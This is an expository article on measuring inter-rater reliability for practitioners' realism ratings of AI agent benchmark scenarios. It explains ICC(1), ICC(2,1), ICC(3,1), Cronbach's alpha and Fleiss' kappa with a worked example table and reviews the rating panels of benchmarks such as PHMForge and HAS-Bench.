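# Inter-rater reliability for expert realism ratings of benchmark scenarios: Cronbach's alpha, ICC(1), ICC(2) and Fleiss' kappa

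## What a realism panel does and what reliability means

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring how a system handles them. When the system is an AI agent, a program that uses tools to carry out requests, each test case usually imitates part of someone's job and is called a scenario. Scenarios that benchmark builders write, or generate with language models, may not match the real job, so many builders ask a panel of practitioners, people who do the job for a living, to score how closely each scenario resembles their work. These scores are called realism ratings. Practitioners seldom give identical scores, and builders often publish statistics on how consistent the panel was. Four common ones are Cronbach's alpha, two intraclass correlations known as ICC(1) and ICC(2), and Fleiss' kappa.

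The four statistics measure different things, so very different values for the same ratings need not be a mistake. For *AssetOpsBench*, a benchmark for agents that help run and maintain industrial equipment, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had experts rate 25 scenarios. They reported an alpha of 0.887, an ICC(1) of 0.233, an ICC(2) of 0.882 and a kappa of 0.209. Each statistic has a maximum of 1, so the panel looks excellent on alpha and ICC(2) but poor on ICC(1) and kappa.

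### Scenarios, and why their realism matters

Scenario 507 of AssetOpsBench is an example of what a realism panel rates. It contains a request and a description of a correct response. The request is for the predicted energy consumption of Chiller 9, a machine in a data centre's cooling system, for the week of 27 April 2020. The agent should find the right sensor, notice that the chiller's power input reads 0.0 from 20 to 25 April because the machine was not running, and report that there is not enough data for a forecast. Patel and colleagues store every scenario as a record with an identifier, a type, the text of the request, a category and the expected response.

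A practitioner can find a task's situation realistic and still object to what the task expects of the agent. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) had reviewers judge the two separately for *CoworkerBench*, a benchmark that places an agent among simulated colleagues for a working day. In 198 reviews of 99 tasks, reviewers found the situation realistic 178 times and the expectations realistic 182 times.

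An unrealistic scenario can make an agent look worse or better than it is. An agent may fail because the scenario withholds something any employee would know, or demands conduct nobody in the trade would expect. For this reason, Barres and colleagues hold that a failure should count against an agent only if the task is realistic and fair. An agent may also pass because the scenario leaves out the awkward part of the job, and this error is easier to miss. According to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), many automatically generated benchmarks capture only "simplified fragments of real work". Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example from mathematics in *Measuring what Matters*. The AIME, an American school competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on those questions alone would not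 predict how it copes with larger numbers.

The same review covered 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% relied entirely on constructed ones. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its builders claimed. Asking practitioners is one of the cheaper ways to get such evidence. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026), drawing on experience with a benchmark of command-line tasks, writes that one sign of the best tasks is that an experienced practitioner recognizes them.

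Builders use realism panels to improve scenarios and to provide evidence that they are realistic. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts from eight professional domains assessed realism and feasibility during construction, and the builders used their comments to revise tasks and scoring criteria. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark on predicting machine failures, reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 for realism ratings on a sample of 30 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and is a very different statistic from Cronbach's alpha. Builders don't need a reliability statistic to revise scenarios in response to comments, but if they publish the ratings as evidence, readers need to know what the statistic measures.

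### Agreement, reliability and validity

Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, note that researchers often use "reliability" and "agreement" interchangeably, although the two are distinct. Agreement is the degree to which raters give the same target the same score. Reliability is how well the scores distinguish targets from one another, measured as the share of score variance that comes from real differences between targets. In a realism panel, the targets are normally the scenarios.

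Agreement and reliability can each occur without the other. Suppose two engineers rate four scenarios on a scale from 1 to 3. One gives 1, 1, 2, 2 and the other gives 2, 2, 3, 3. They never give a scenario the same score, but both rate the last two scenarios one point higher than the first two. If both engineers instead give every scenario a 2, they agree perfectly, but their ratings don't distinguish between the scenarios.

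Real data can come close to the first of these patterns. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, describe a case in which two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. The experts chose the same category for 23 recordings, or 69.7%. On all ten of the others, one expert chose the category exactly one step more serious. The experts never put two recordings in opposite orders. They differ almost entirely in severity, which matters a great deal if a "pathological" reading sends someone to surgery and much less if the aim is to rank the recordings.

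Reliability also depends on how much the rated targets vary. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, gives a hypothetical example in which raters score therapists' empathy from 1 to 5. At a community clinic, the therapists vary widely and reliability is good. At a university clinic that trains its staff in empathy, the same raters give nearly everyone a 4 or a 5, and reliability falls even though their errors may be no larger. Similarly, a panel's reliability will tend to be lower when a benchmark's scenarios are more uniformly realistic, because there is less variation to detect.

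Validity is separate from both: it is the extent to which the ratings measure what they are meant to measure, in this case resemblance to real work. Hallgren points out that raters can give very similar scores on an instrument that fails to do this. For instance, a panel might give high marks to any scenario that contains the right jargon. Its members would agree and their scores would clearly separate the scenarios, but the ratings would measure vocabulary instead of realism.

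Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, which help clarify what a realism panel can show. Face validity is whether a test looks like a fair representation of its subject, and a practitioner who reads a scenario and ticks "realistic" supplies evidence of it. Ecological validity is the test's relevance to real settings, for which that tick is more indirect evidence. Content validity is coverage of everything important in the subject. A panel that rates scenarios one at a time cannot establish it, because the panel doesn't see what the builders left out. Builders can get closer to real work by having practitioners do the tasks. Barres and colleagues did this with 54 professionals, who worked through the workdays and then rated their realism at 3.8 out of 5 on average. That rating is still an opinion, but it is based on more than reading the task description.

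### The example table

All later calculations use the invented ratings below. Five raters, A to E, each scored eight scenarios, S1 to S8, as 1 (not realistic), 2 (realistic) or 3 (highly realistic).

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E | Scenario mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| S2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| S3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| S4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 |
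| S5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| S6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| S7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| S8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Rater mean | 2.25 | 2.625 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.175 |

The five raters don't all agree on any scenario. On each of S1 to S4, one rater differs from the other four. On S5, S6 and S8, all three scores occur, and B rated S8 "highly realistic" while C, D and E rated it "not realistic". A builder who had asked only B would have put S8 level with S1, and one who had asked only E would have put S3 above S1.

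The scenario means are more orderly than the individual ratings. They run from 2.8 for S1 and S2 down to 1.6 for S7 and S8. Removing any single rater leaves S1 and S2 with the two highest means and S7 and S8 with the two lowest, except that S5 ties with S7 when rater A is removed. The raters disagree within the rows, but the means in the last column still give a fairly steady ordering.

Scenarios with the same mean can differ in how much raters agreed, which matters when deciding which one to rewrite. S3 and S6 both average 2.2, but four of the five raters gave S3 a 2, while S6 received two 3s, two 2s and a 1.

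### What a rating is made of

The statistics rest on a simple picture of where a rating comes from. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set it out for measurements in general. For a realism panel it reads:

rating = grand mean + scenario effect + rater's leniency + residual

Rater j's rating of scenario i is xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ. The grand mean μ is the general level of all the ratings, and the scenario effect sᵢ is how far scenario i lies above or below that level. Leniency cⱼ is rater j's tendency to score all scenarios higher or lower than other raters do. The residual eᵢⱼ is what remains.

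Take B's surprising 3 for S8. The grand mean of the table is 2.175. S8 averages 1.6, which is 0.575 below it, and B averages 2.625, which is 0.45 above it. From these the expected rating is 2.175 − 0.575 + 0.45 = 2.05. B gave a 3, so the residual is 0.95. B's leniency accounts for part of the high score, and the larger part is peculiar to B's view of S8. (These are estimates. With five raters and eight scenarios, each mean has some chance variation in it, and so does each effect.)

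A residual can have different causes. B may have worked on the kind of equipment in S8 and know that such requests do come in, or B may have clicked the wrong button. Statisticians call the first an interaction, because it belongs to one particular pairing of rater and scenario, and the second error. One rating per pair isn't enough to tell them apart. Liljequist and colleagues merge them into a single noise term and show that this leaves the mathematics unchanged. However, the merger makes the results harder to interpret, because some of the noise may be expertise.

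The model also fits a three-point scale only roughly. For B's rating of S1 it predicts 2.175 + 0.625 + 0.45 = 3.25, a score B could not have given. It assumes that the step from "not realistic" to "realistic" is as large as the step from "realistic" to "highly realistic". Vanbelle and colleagues call the numbers on such scales mere labels and say that equal spacing is commonly assumed but is not built into the scale.

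Reliability is the variance of the scenario effects divided by the sum of that variance and the variance that the user of the ratings counts as error. A reliability of 0.80 means that 80% of the variance in the scores reflects differences between scenarios. Whether leniency counts as error depends on what the ratings are for. If a builder keeps every scenario with an average of at least 2, leniency is a source of error, because a lenient panel will let through scenarios that a severe one would reject. If the builder only wants to rank the scenarios, and every rater has scored all of them, leniency raises or lowers all the averages together without changing the ranking.

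The four statistics treat these pieces differently. ICC(1) is the reliability of one rater's score, with leniency counted as part of the noise. ICC(2) is the reliability of the average of all the ratings a scenario receives. *Comparability of Self-Ratings and Observer Ratings in Occupational Psychosocial Risk Assessments* uses the name in this sense, which is different from ICC(2,1). Cronbach's alpha is the reliability of a sum or average across the columns of a table. It ignores differences between the column means, so leniency drops out when the raters are in the columns, as above. Fleiss' kappa treats 1, 2 and 3 as names of categories, so a 2 against a 3 counts as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 3. It measures how often two raters choose the same category for a scenario, beyond what the overall frequencies of the categories would produce by chance.

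## Choosing the raters, the scenarios and the scale

Benchmark builders choose the raters, the scenarios and the questions on the rating form before anyone gives a rating. These choices determine much of what the panel's ratings can show, and no reliability statistic can correct a poor one.

### Who should rate

A job title is only a rough guide to whether someone does the work that a scenario imitates. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *CRMArena-Pro*, needed people who could judge a simulated version of Salesforce, software companies use to track customers and sales. They advertised for ten sales job titles, then asked candidates how often they used Salesforce and kept only those who answered "several times a day". The 20 people they chose include a project manager and a portal administrator. Neither title is among the ten, which suggests that Salesforce use mattered more than job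 title in the selection.

Raters need to know the job a scenario depicts, even if they are experts in AI. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three computer-science graduate students rate the realism of recorded agent runs, which the benchmark uses to test whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour. The students had done research on agent safety, so they could judge whether a tool's description looked like a real one. But in one of the published examples an underwriter asks an agent to assess a company for funding, and in another a user asks an agent to change a patient's COVID-19 status. An underwriter or a nurse could better judge whether people make such requests.

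Whether the raters wrote the scenarios also matters. Authors know what they meant, so they may fill in details that the text leaves out, and they have a stake in a good score. Outside raters avoid both problems but need time to become familiar with the benchmark. Huang and colleagues gave theirs five minutes to look over the simulated system and 45 minutes to attempt tasks from the benchmark before they rated anything. If outside raters are too scarce or too expensive, a benchmark builder can at least make sure that nobody rates their own scenarios.

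For a benchmark that covers several trades, the raters' specialties should match the scenarios. *OfficeTown* assigned experts by specialization, experience and familiarity with the files and standards of the job. It also had reviewers record how well they knew the kind of work in each task. In 98.9% of 1,011 records, the reviewer was familiar or very familiar with it. This question is easy to add, and the answers let a builder check later whether odd ratings came from people working outside their field.

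Matching raters to scenarios by field makes average ratings hard to compare across fields. If only lawyers rate the legal scenarios and only engineers rate the engineering ones, a higher average for the legal scenarios might mean that they are more realistic or that the lawyers are more lenient, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings alone.

### Which scenarios each rater sees

The panel can rate every scenario if the benchmark is small enough. For *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, three experts each reviewed all 155 cases. Larger benchmarks usually need a sample, which should be random because builders who pick by hand will be tempted to choose their best scenarios.

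A simple random sample can miss a small category. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the scenarios into groups and drawing at random within each. For example, the benchmark in *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 397 tasks in which agents work with simulated people. The researchers selected 79 of them for human review, with at least two from every group they had defined. As a result, the reviewers saw 10 of the 27 bargaining tasks but only 15 of the 100 telecom tasks. An overall figure from such a sample should weight each domain by its size in the full benchmark. Here, weighting the six domains changes the share of scenarios that passed the review only slightly, from 91.1% to 91.2%.

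The sample should not depend on how agents performed. Tasks that agents fail may be odder than the rest, so a sample full of them could make the benchmark look less realistic than it is. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents on requests tied to first-person recordings, sampled 40 tasks by type without using the models' results.

The next decision is which raters score which scenarios. In a crossed design, every rater scores every scenario, as in the example table. In a rotating design, only some of the raters score each scenario, and the combination changes from one scenario to the next. Rotation requires fewer reviews. Wu and colleagues, for example, sent each scenario to three of their four reviewers, which took 237 reviews instead of the 316 a crossed design would have taken.

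Rotation confounds rater leniency with differences between scenarios. Suppose that only A and B had rated S8 in the example table, and only C and D had rated S3. S8 would average 2.5 and S3 would average 2.0, whereas the full panel's averages are 1.6 and 2.2. The difference between the two scenarios changes by 1.1 points. About 0.44 of that comes from leniency, since A and B are more generous than C and D. The rest comes from residuals, which two ratings are too few to average out. A crossed design removes the leniency component.

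A builder who cannot use a crossed design can limit the effect of differences in rater leniency by balancing the rotation, so that every pair of raters shares about the same number of scenarios, or by having all the raters score a small common set. The common set gives a direct estimate of each rater's leniency. It also helps with the lawyers and engineers above, provided it contains scenarios that both groups can judge.

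Whether every rater scores every scenario affects which statistics can be used later. Cronbach's alpha is simplest to compute on a table without gaps, which a crossed design provides. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses Krippendorff's alpha for agreement on its scoring decisions because that statistic can handle raters who cover different subsets. The number of raters per scenario is a separate choice that depends on how reliable the average rating has to be.

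### The rating form

Published scales vary in their number of points. Wu and colleagues used three, from 0 to 2, and SkillSafetyBench used eleven, from 0 to 10. Raters cannot express differences they see if a scale has too few points, but if it has too many, they may give different scores to a scenario they consider equally realistic.

Even a five-point scale can produce poor agreement, as it did for *BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write test questions. Two raters scored 150 items from 1 to 5 on qualities such as ambiguity and solvability. The researchers attribute the poor agreement to differences in how the raters used the scale and to ceiling effects, which occur when most scores are near the top. They kept the scores as rough diagnostics and based their quantitative results on a yes-or-no question about fatal flaws.

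Written anchors, which describe what each score means, are the usual remedy when raters use a scale differently. Wu and colleagues provide good anchors for realism. A 2 means a plausible workflow in which people's roles, knowledge and decisions are natural. A 1 means a broadly plausible scenario with some mildly artificial details. A 0 means an implausible workflow or a scenario that exists only to force a human into the task. Anchors like "acceptable" and "excellent" help less, because each rater still has to decide how realistic a scenario must be to count as acceptable.

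The middle point of a rating scale needs care. On the scale that Li and colleagues used, a 3 meant "uncertain or mixed", so it could come from a rater who did not know or from one who knew the scenario was half right. Huang and colleagues separated these cases by using a five-point scale with a neutral middle for objects that combined realistic and unrealistic features, and a separate option for raters who were unfamiliar with the object.

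A single question about realism also doesn't show why a scenario is unrealistic. Scenario 507 of AssetOpsBench, the request for Chiller 9's energy forecast, could fail in at least three ways. An engineer might never word a request like that, the sensor readings might look wrong for a machine that is switched off, or nobody might want such a forecast. With separate questions on wording, data and task, the builder would know which of these to fix. SkillSafetyBench instead combines realism with safety relevance in one score, for whether a case is a plausible attack that can cause materially unsafe behaviour, so it is hard to know how to score an attack that is plausible but harmless.

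Asking separate questions can also lead to overinterpretation. Li and colleagues asked about four aspects of each agent run, and the average ratings ranged from 4.02 for the user's request to 4.15 for the tool definitions. They suggest that requests scored lowest because simulated users put all the background into one message, whereas real users may write less or spread it over several. This is plausible, but only one of the three students rated requests lowest, and another gave the lowest score to tool definitions, which had the highest average. A spread of 0.13 points is too small to support much interpretation when the raters order the aspects differently.

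Raters should be required to comment on their ratings. Huang and colleagues required a rationale with the ratings. EgoUseBench required an explanation only for tasks marked "problem" or "uncertain", which is quicker but gives a tired reviewer a reason to choose "acceptable". Comments also help the builder interpret ambiguous residuals. If B had written next to S8 that such requests come in every month, the builder would know that the surprising 3 was not a mistake.

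Finally, raters should not see information that could sway them, most obviously the other raters' scores. In CoworkerBench, three groups judged the tasks without seeing one another's answers: reviewers, quality-control staff and the people who worked through the tasks. EgoUseBench hid the models' results as well. Discussion is useful for fixing scenarios, but it should come after raters have given the scores used in the statistics. EvoCowork computes its agreement figure on the ratings from before the raters resolved their differences.

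### Control items

Control items can show whether a panel that gives a benchmark an average of 2.5 out of 3 found it realistic or would give 2.5 to anything that looks professional. The builder mixes some real work requests and some deliberately implausible scenarios in with the rest, in the same format, and does not tell the raters which are which.

Suppose the real requests average 2.6, the implausible ones 1.3 and the benchmark's own scenarios 2.5. The raters can tell real requests from implausible ones, and they rate the benchmark close to real work. If the implausible scenarios also average 2.5, the benchmark's score is very little evidence that its scenarios are realistic. The real requests also provide a baseline, which may be low because real work is often badly worded and short of context. If they average only 2.1, the same average is a good score for the benchmark.

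The implausible scenarios should contain mistakes that a practitioner would catch and an outsider would miss, such as a fault code that belongs to a different type of machine. Rejecting an absurd request shows only that the rater was paying attention. Real requests may be harder to get because they contain confidential details. *PHMForge* plans to derive future scenarios from anonymized work orders, and such orders could also serve as controls.

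Controls should stay out of the reliability calculation. They are chosen to be extreme, so they add variance between targets and make the panel look better at distinguishing ordinary scenarios than it is. Adding two controls that all five raters score 1 and two that they all score 3 would raise the variance of the scenario means in the example table from 0.21 to 0.51, without changing the ratings of S1 to S8.

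*WorkBorne* (2026) used a related design in which two experts rated tasks from three construction methods, including the benchmark's own, without knowing which method had produced which task. This design can show that one method gives more realistic tasks than another, but not how close the best method's tasks come to actual work, because the experts did not also rate real requests.

### The PHMForge panel

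The PHMForge benchmark has 99 scenarios, of which 75 concern engines, bearings, motors and similar machines and 24 concern lithium-ion batteries. In PHMForge's own study, experts rated a stratified sample of 30 from the first group and none from the second. Two experts scored each sampled scenario without seeing each other's scores, and the pairs rotated so that no two experts rated the whole sample together. They rated realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer, each on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

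Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78 for realism (95% interval 0.71 to 0.85), 0.74 for difficulty and 0.82 for correctness. The builders suggest that experts agreed less on realism than on correctness because some had worked in aerospace and others with rotating equipment, so they had different ideas of what is normal. If so, matching experts more closely to scenarios might have raised agreement on realism.

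On 7 of the 30 scenarios, the two experts differed by two or more points on at least one of the three questions. Each expert first reread the scenario alongside the other's score, and if they still disagreed, they discussed it with a third expert. The builders revised six of the seven scenarios and replaced the other. This process was probably the most useful thing the panel did, but it covered only the sampled scenarios. If the other 45 scenarios about machines are similar, about ten of them would have produced disagreements this large.

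The alpha of 0.78 needs careful interpretation for three reasons. First, the raters came from the small group that wrote the scenarios, and members of that group had already reviewed them for realism during the writing, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared idea of what a PHMForge scenario should look like. Second, the realism question was mostly about wording. Raters judged whether the request reflects authentic industrial discourse, including the speaker's voice, the terminology and the urgency, so a well-phrased request for something no plant needs could score well. Third, alpha does not show whether the experts found the scenarios realistic, because scores between 1 and 3 can produce the same alpha as scores between 2 and 4.

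### Language models as raters

PHMForge also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, rate the 30 scenarios on the same scales. Alpha between the model's ratings and the experts' consensus was 0.55 for realism, 0.58 for difficulty and 0.71 for the correctness of the reference answer. The model tended to rate realism too high and difficulty too low. The paper concluded that the human consensus should remain the authority.

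The comparison may even overstate how well the model does against the experts, because the 0.78 comes from pairs of individual experts, while the model's 0.55 is against a consensus, which should contain less noise than one expert's score. But a model with a low alpha can still be useful. If it scores every scenario one point too high but ranks them correctly, it could help a builder find the weakest ones, whereas a model that gives nearly everything a 4 could not. Krippendorff's alpha penalizes both errors, and the published figures don't separate them.

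Claude Sonnet 4.0 dates from 2025, and newer models do better on at least some rating tasks. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday online work, GPT-5.4 and two people scored 72 parts of agents' results against written criteria. Corrected for chance, the model's agreement with the people averaged 0.628, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.642. But these raters were given the criteria and verified findings. To judge realism, a rater has to know what requests a maintenance desk receives, and the scenario doesn't contain that information. PHMForge's results fit this explanation, since the model did best on the question it could check against a cited source.

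So the PHMForge result is weak evidence about what current models can do, and a builder who wants to use a model as a rater should test it on control items and on some scenarios that practitioners have rated. Even better models will need checking against practitioners, because a model's rating is a prediction of what practitioners would say, while a practitioner's rating is evidence based on whether that person has received such requests.

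Models can still help screen scenarios earlier on. Wu and colleagues had a panel of language models review scenarios for realism and other qualities, revised or removed those that did poorly, and then had people check a sample. If the models' ratings are too high, as Claude Sonnet 4.0's were, this filter will let through some unrealistic scenarios. Its rejections are more informative, because a scenario has to look quite bad to get a low score from a model that usually gives high ones.

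### Four other panels

The other panels differ from PHMForge's in almost every respect, including what they report.

| Benchmark | Raters | What they rated | Raters per item | Consistency figure covering realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRMArena-Pro, Huang and colleagues | 20 outside professionals | Two simulated Salesforce systems and their records | Up to 10 | None |
| HAS-Bench, Wu and colleagues | 4 human reviewers | 79 scenarios | 3 | 0.78 exact agreement, over ten questions |
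| ATBench, Li and colleagues | 3 graduate students | 50 agent runs each | Unclear | None |
| *OfficeTown* | 71 experts matched by specialty | 1,051 candidate tasks | Unclear | None |

CRMArena-Pro has the most independent raters, but they judged the system and its data rather than the benchmark's individual test cases. Huang and colleagues report that 66.7% of experts found the business-to-business version realistic or very realistic, and 62.3% said the same of the business-to-consumer version. Each version had ten experts, so 62.3% cannot be a share of people and is presumably a share of all their ratings.

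For ATBench, it would help to know whether the three students rated the same 50 runs. If they did, Li and colleagues could compute inter-rater reliability from data they already have. If each student rated a different 50, no statistic can separate the students' leniency from the realism of their runs.

OfficeTown's experts gave feedback on far more tasks than the 406 in the final benchmark. There are fewer records of familiarity than candidate tasks, which suggests that most tasks had a single reviewer. The feedback was meant for revising tasks, and one reviewer is enough for that, but measuring agreement between raters requires at least two ratings of the same task. Experts gave feedback on 394 of the final tasks, and the builders adapted tasks afterwards without a new round of human review.

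HAS-Bench is the only one of the four that reports a figure for agreement. That figure is 0.78, the same as PHMForge's alpha for realism, but the two are not comparable. Wu and colleagues' figure is the share of scores on which all three HAS-Bench reviewers chose the same number, with no correction for chance. It also pools ten questions, of which one is about realism and seven are about whether the scenario is complete and consistent. They add that at least two of the three reviewers agreed on 97% of the scores, but on a three-point scale, at least two of three people choosing at random would agree 78% of the time.

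## ICC(1): how reliable one rater is

The three HAS-Bench reviewers agreed exactly on 78% of the scores, but that doesn't show whether their scores separate the more realistic scenarios from the less realistic. An intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures this. The ratings of one scenario form a "class", and their order within it doesn't matter. ICC(1) is the version for a single rating.

### A share of variance and a correlation

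ICC(1) rests on a simpler model than the one given earlier. It merges a rater's leniency and the residual into a single noise term, so that rater j's rating of scenario i is xᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + wᵢⱼ. If the noise is unrelated to the scenario effect, the variance of the ratings is the scenario variance σ²ₛ plus the noise variance σ²w, and ICC(1) is the scenarios' share of the total:

ICC(1) = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²w)

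The same fraction is also the correlation between two different raters' ratings of the same scenario. Both ratings contain the scenario effect sᵢ and their noise terms are independent, so their covariance is σ²ₛ. Each rating has variance σ²ₛ + σ²w. Because the two variances are equal, the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, or σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²w).

An ICC(1) of 0.26 therefore means that scenarios account for 26% of the variance in single ratings, and also that two raters' scores for the same scenario correlate at 0.26. This correlation is already the share of variance and does not need to be squared, because both scores are noisy measurements of the scenario effect. Squaring would be right for the correlation between a single rating and the scenario effect itself, which is the square root of 0.26, or about 0.51.

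### The calculation on the example table

The two variances are estimated from two mean squares, which are averages of squared deviations.

The mean square within scenarios, MSW, measures how much raters differ on the same scenario. In the example table, the variance of the five ratings is 0.2 for S1, where four raters gave a 3 and one gave a 2, and 0.8 for S8, where the scores run from 1 to 3. MSW is the average of these variances over all eight scenarios, 0.3875, and it estimates σ²w.

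The mean square between scenarios, MSB, measures how much the scenario means differ. It is the variance of the means multiplied by the number of raters k, here 0.2107 × 5 = 1.054. Multiplying by k makes MSB comparable with MSW. Averaging five ratings leaves a fifth of the noise variance in each mean, so the expected variance of the means is σ²ₛ + σ²w/5, and the expected MSB is five times that, 5σ²ₛ + σ²w. If the scenarios were all equally realistic, MSB would tend to be close to MSW. Subtracting MSW from MSB and dividing by five estimates the scenario variance as (1.054 − 0.3875) / 5 = 0.133.

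Putting both estimates into the definition and multiplying through by k gives the usual formula:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW) = 0.666 / 2.604 = 0.26

The other definition provides a check. The table contains 80 pairs of ratings of the same scenario, ten for each of the eight scenarios. Entering every pair in both orders gives a correlation of 0.22. This differs from the result based on MSB because the correlation divides the variation between scenarios by eight, the number of scenarios, whereas MSB divides it by seven to allow for estimating the grand mean from the same data. With 100 scenarios the two results would be almost identical.

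The variance of the scenario means overstates σ²ₛ unless the noise left in those means is subtracted. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) skips this subtraction when it applies ICC(1) to AI agents, with tasks in place of scenarios and repeated runs in place of raters. It runs most agents 64 times per task, so little noise remains in a task's mean. With five raters, much more remains, and skipping the subtraction would raise the example table's value from 0.26 to 0.35. Even if the scenarios did not differ at all, the result would be about 0.17.

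### Separating leniency from the residual

Every rater in the example table scored every scenario, so we can separate leniency from the residual. The rater mean square is the variance of the five rater means times the number of scenarios, 0.10625 × 8 = 0.850. The residual mean square, which covers variation that neither the scenario nor the rater's leniency explains, is 0.321. As before, we subtract the residual mean square and divide, here by the number of scenarios, which gives a leniency variance of (0.850 − 0.321) / 8 = 0.066.

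| Source of variance | Estimate | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | 0.146 | 27% |
| Leniency | 0.066 | 12% |
| Residual | 0.321 | 60% |

Most of the noise is residual, so getting B to rate more strictly and C more generously would make only a small difference to this panel.

Two further single-rater statistics follow from this split. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, call them ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1). ICC(2,1) counts leniency as error, so it is the scenarios' share of the whole total. ICC(3,1) leaves leniency out. With MSR for the rater mean square, MSE for the residual one and n for the number of scenarios, the formulas are:

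ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSR − MSE)/n) = 0.27

ICC(3,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) = 0.31

ICC(1) and ICC(2,1) both count differences in rater leniency as error, but their values differ slightly. In a crossed design, where every rater rates every scenario, leniency doesn't affect the differences between scenario means. The one-way calculation behind ICC(1) still subtracts leniency when estimating scenario variance, which gives 0.133 instead of 0.146. Shrout and Fleiss point out that ICC(1) understates reliability on average when used on a crossed design.

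The gaps can be much wider. The two engineers described earlier, who gave four scenarios 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, 3, have an ICC(1) of 0.14, an ICC(2,1) of 0.40 and an ICC(3,1) of 1. The engineers differ only in leniency, which ICC(1) and ICC(2,1) count as error and ICC(3,1) ignores.

### Which form fits which panel

ICC(1) suits a panel in which each scenario has its own raters, drawn at random from a larger pool. Differences in rater leniency can't be separated from the residual in such data, so they have to be counted as error.

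Many real panels fall between this design and a crossed one. HAS-Bench sent each scenario to three of four reviewers, so any two scenarios shared at least two reviewers. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) describes the problems this partial overlap causes for ordinary ICCs and proposes a replacement. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark write in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that researchers often analyse these designs as if the raters were all different or all the same across scenarios, for lack of a better option. Their paper provides code that estimates the variances from incomplete tables.

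ICC(2,1) fits a crossed design when the raters are a sample of the practitioners who could have done the rating and the level of the scores matters, as it does when a builder keeps only scenarios scoring at least 2.

Shrout and Fleiss choose ICC(3,1) when the raters on the panel are the only ones of interest and their leniency does not affect the result. Suppose one engineer rates every scenario and the builder correlates the ratings with how often agents succeed. Adding a point to all the engineer's scores would not change the correlation. Shrout and Fleiss use a similar example to argue against the statistician Bartko, who held that raters' reliability should always mean agreement and that a measure ignoring leniency was never appropriate.

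This account combines the question of whether the level of the scores matters with the question of whether the conclusions are meant to extend to other raters. Ten Hove and colleagues treat these separately. They argue that the conclusions are nearly always meant to extend to other raters, because the raters are seldom everyone who could have done the job, and if they were, it is unclear what the ICC would generalize to. This seems right for realism panels, since a builder cares about five particular engineers' opinions mainly as evidence of what engineers in general would think. A builder who only wants a ranking but regards the raters as a sample still uses the same formula as for ICC(3,1).

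The choice between ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) depends on how the builder will use the ratings later, which may differ from how the panel produced them. Suppose five raters all score the same eight scenarios in a pilot, and each then rates a separate batch alone. If the builder pools the batches and looks for the lowest scores, a strict rater's scenarios will look worse than they are, so the builder should report ICC(2,1) from the pilot. If the builder looks for the weakest scenarios within each batch, a rater's leniency doesn't affect the ranking, so ICC(3,1) is appropriate.

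Liljequist and colleagues recommend the more practical approach of computing all three single-rater forms without first choosing a model. If the values are nearly equal, raters don't differ much in leniency and ICC(1) will do. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), the raters do differ in leniency, and ICC(1) is misleading. The example table is a borderline case. Its values of 0.26, 0.27 and 0.31 are close, and a standard test for differences between the rater means falls just short of significance at the 5% level (F = 2.64, where 2.71 is needed). With only eight scenarios, though, the test could easily miss a real difference.

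### Three sets of names

The name "ICC(2)" has at least two meanings. Here it means the reliability of an average rating, as is common in organizational research. *Choosing the best index for the average score intraclass correlation coefficient* (Shieh, 2015) traces this usage to Bartko, James and Bliese. In Shrout and Fleiss's notation, the first number stands for the model, so ICC(2,1) is still the reliability of one rater. McGraw and Wong (1996) introduced a third set of names, which use A for absolute agreement and C for consistency. Differences in leniency between raters count as error only under absolute agreement.

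The table below matches the names. Its last column gives Shrout and Fleiss's results for their own data, in which four judges rated six targets.

| Form | Organizational research | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rating, one-way | ICC(1) | ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | 0.17 |
| One rating, agreement | – | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | 0.29 |
| One rating, consistency | – | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | 0.71 |
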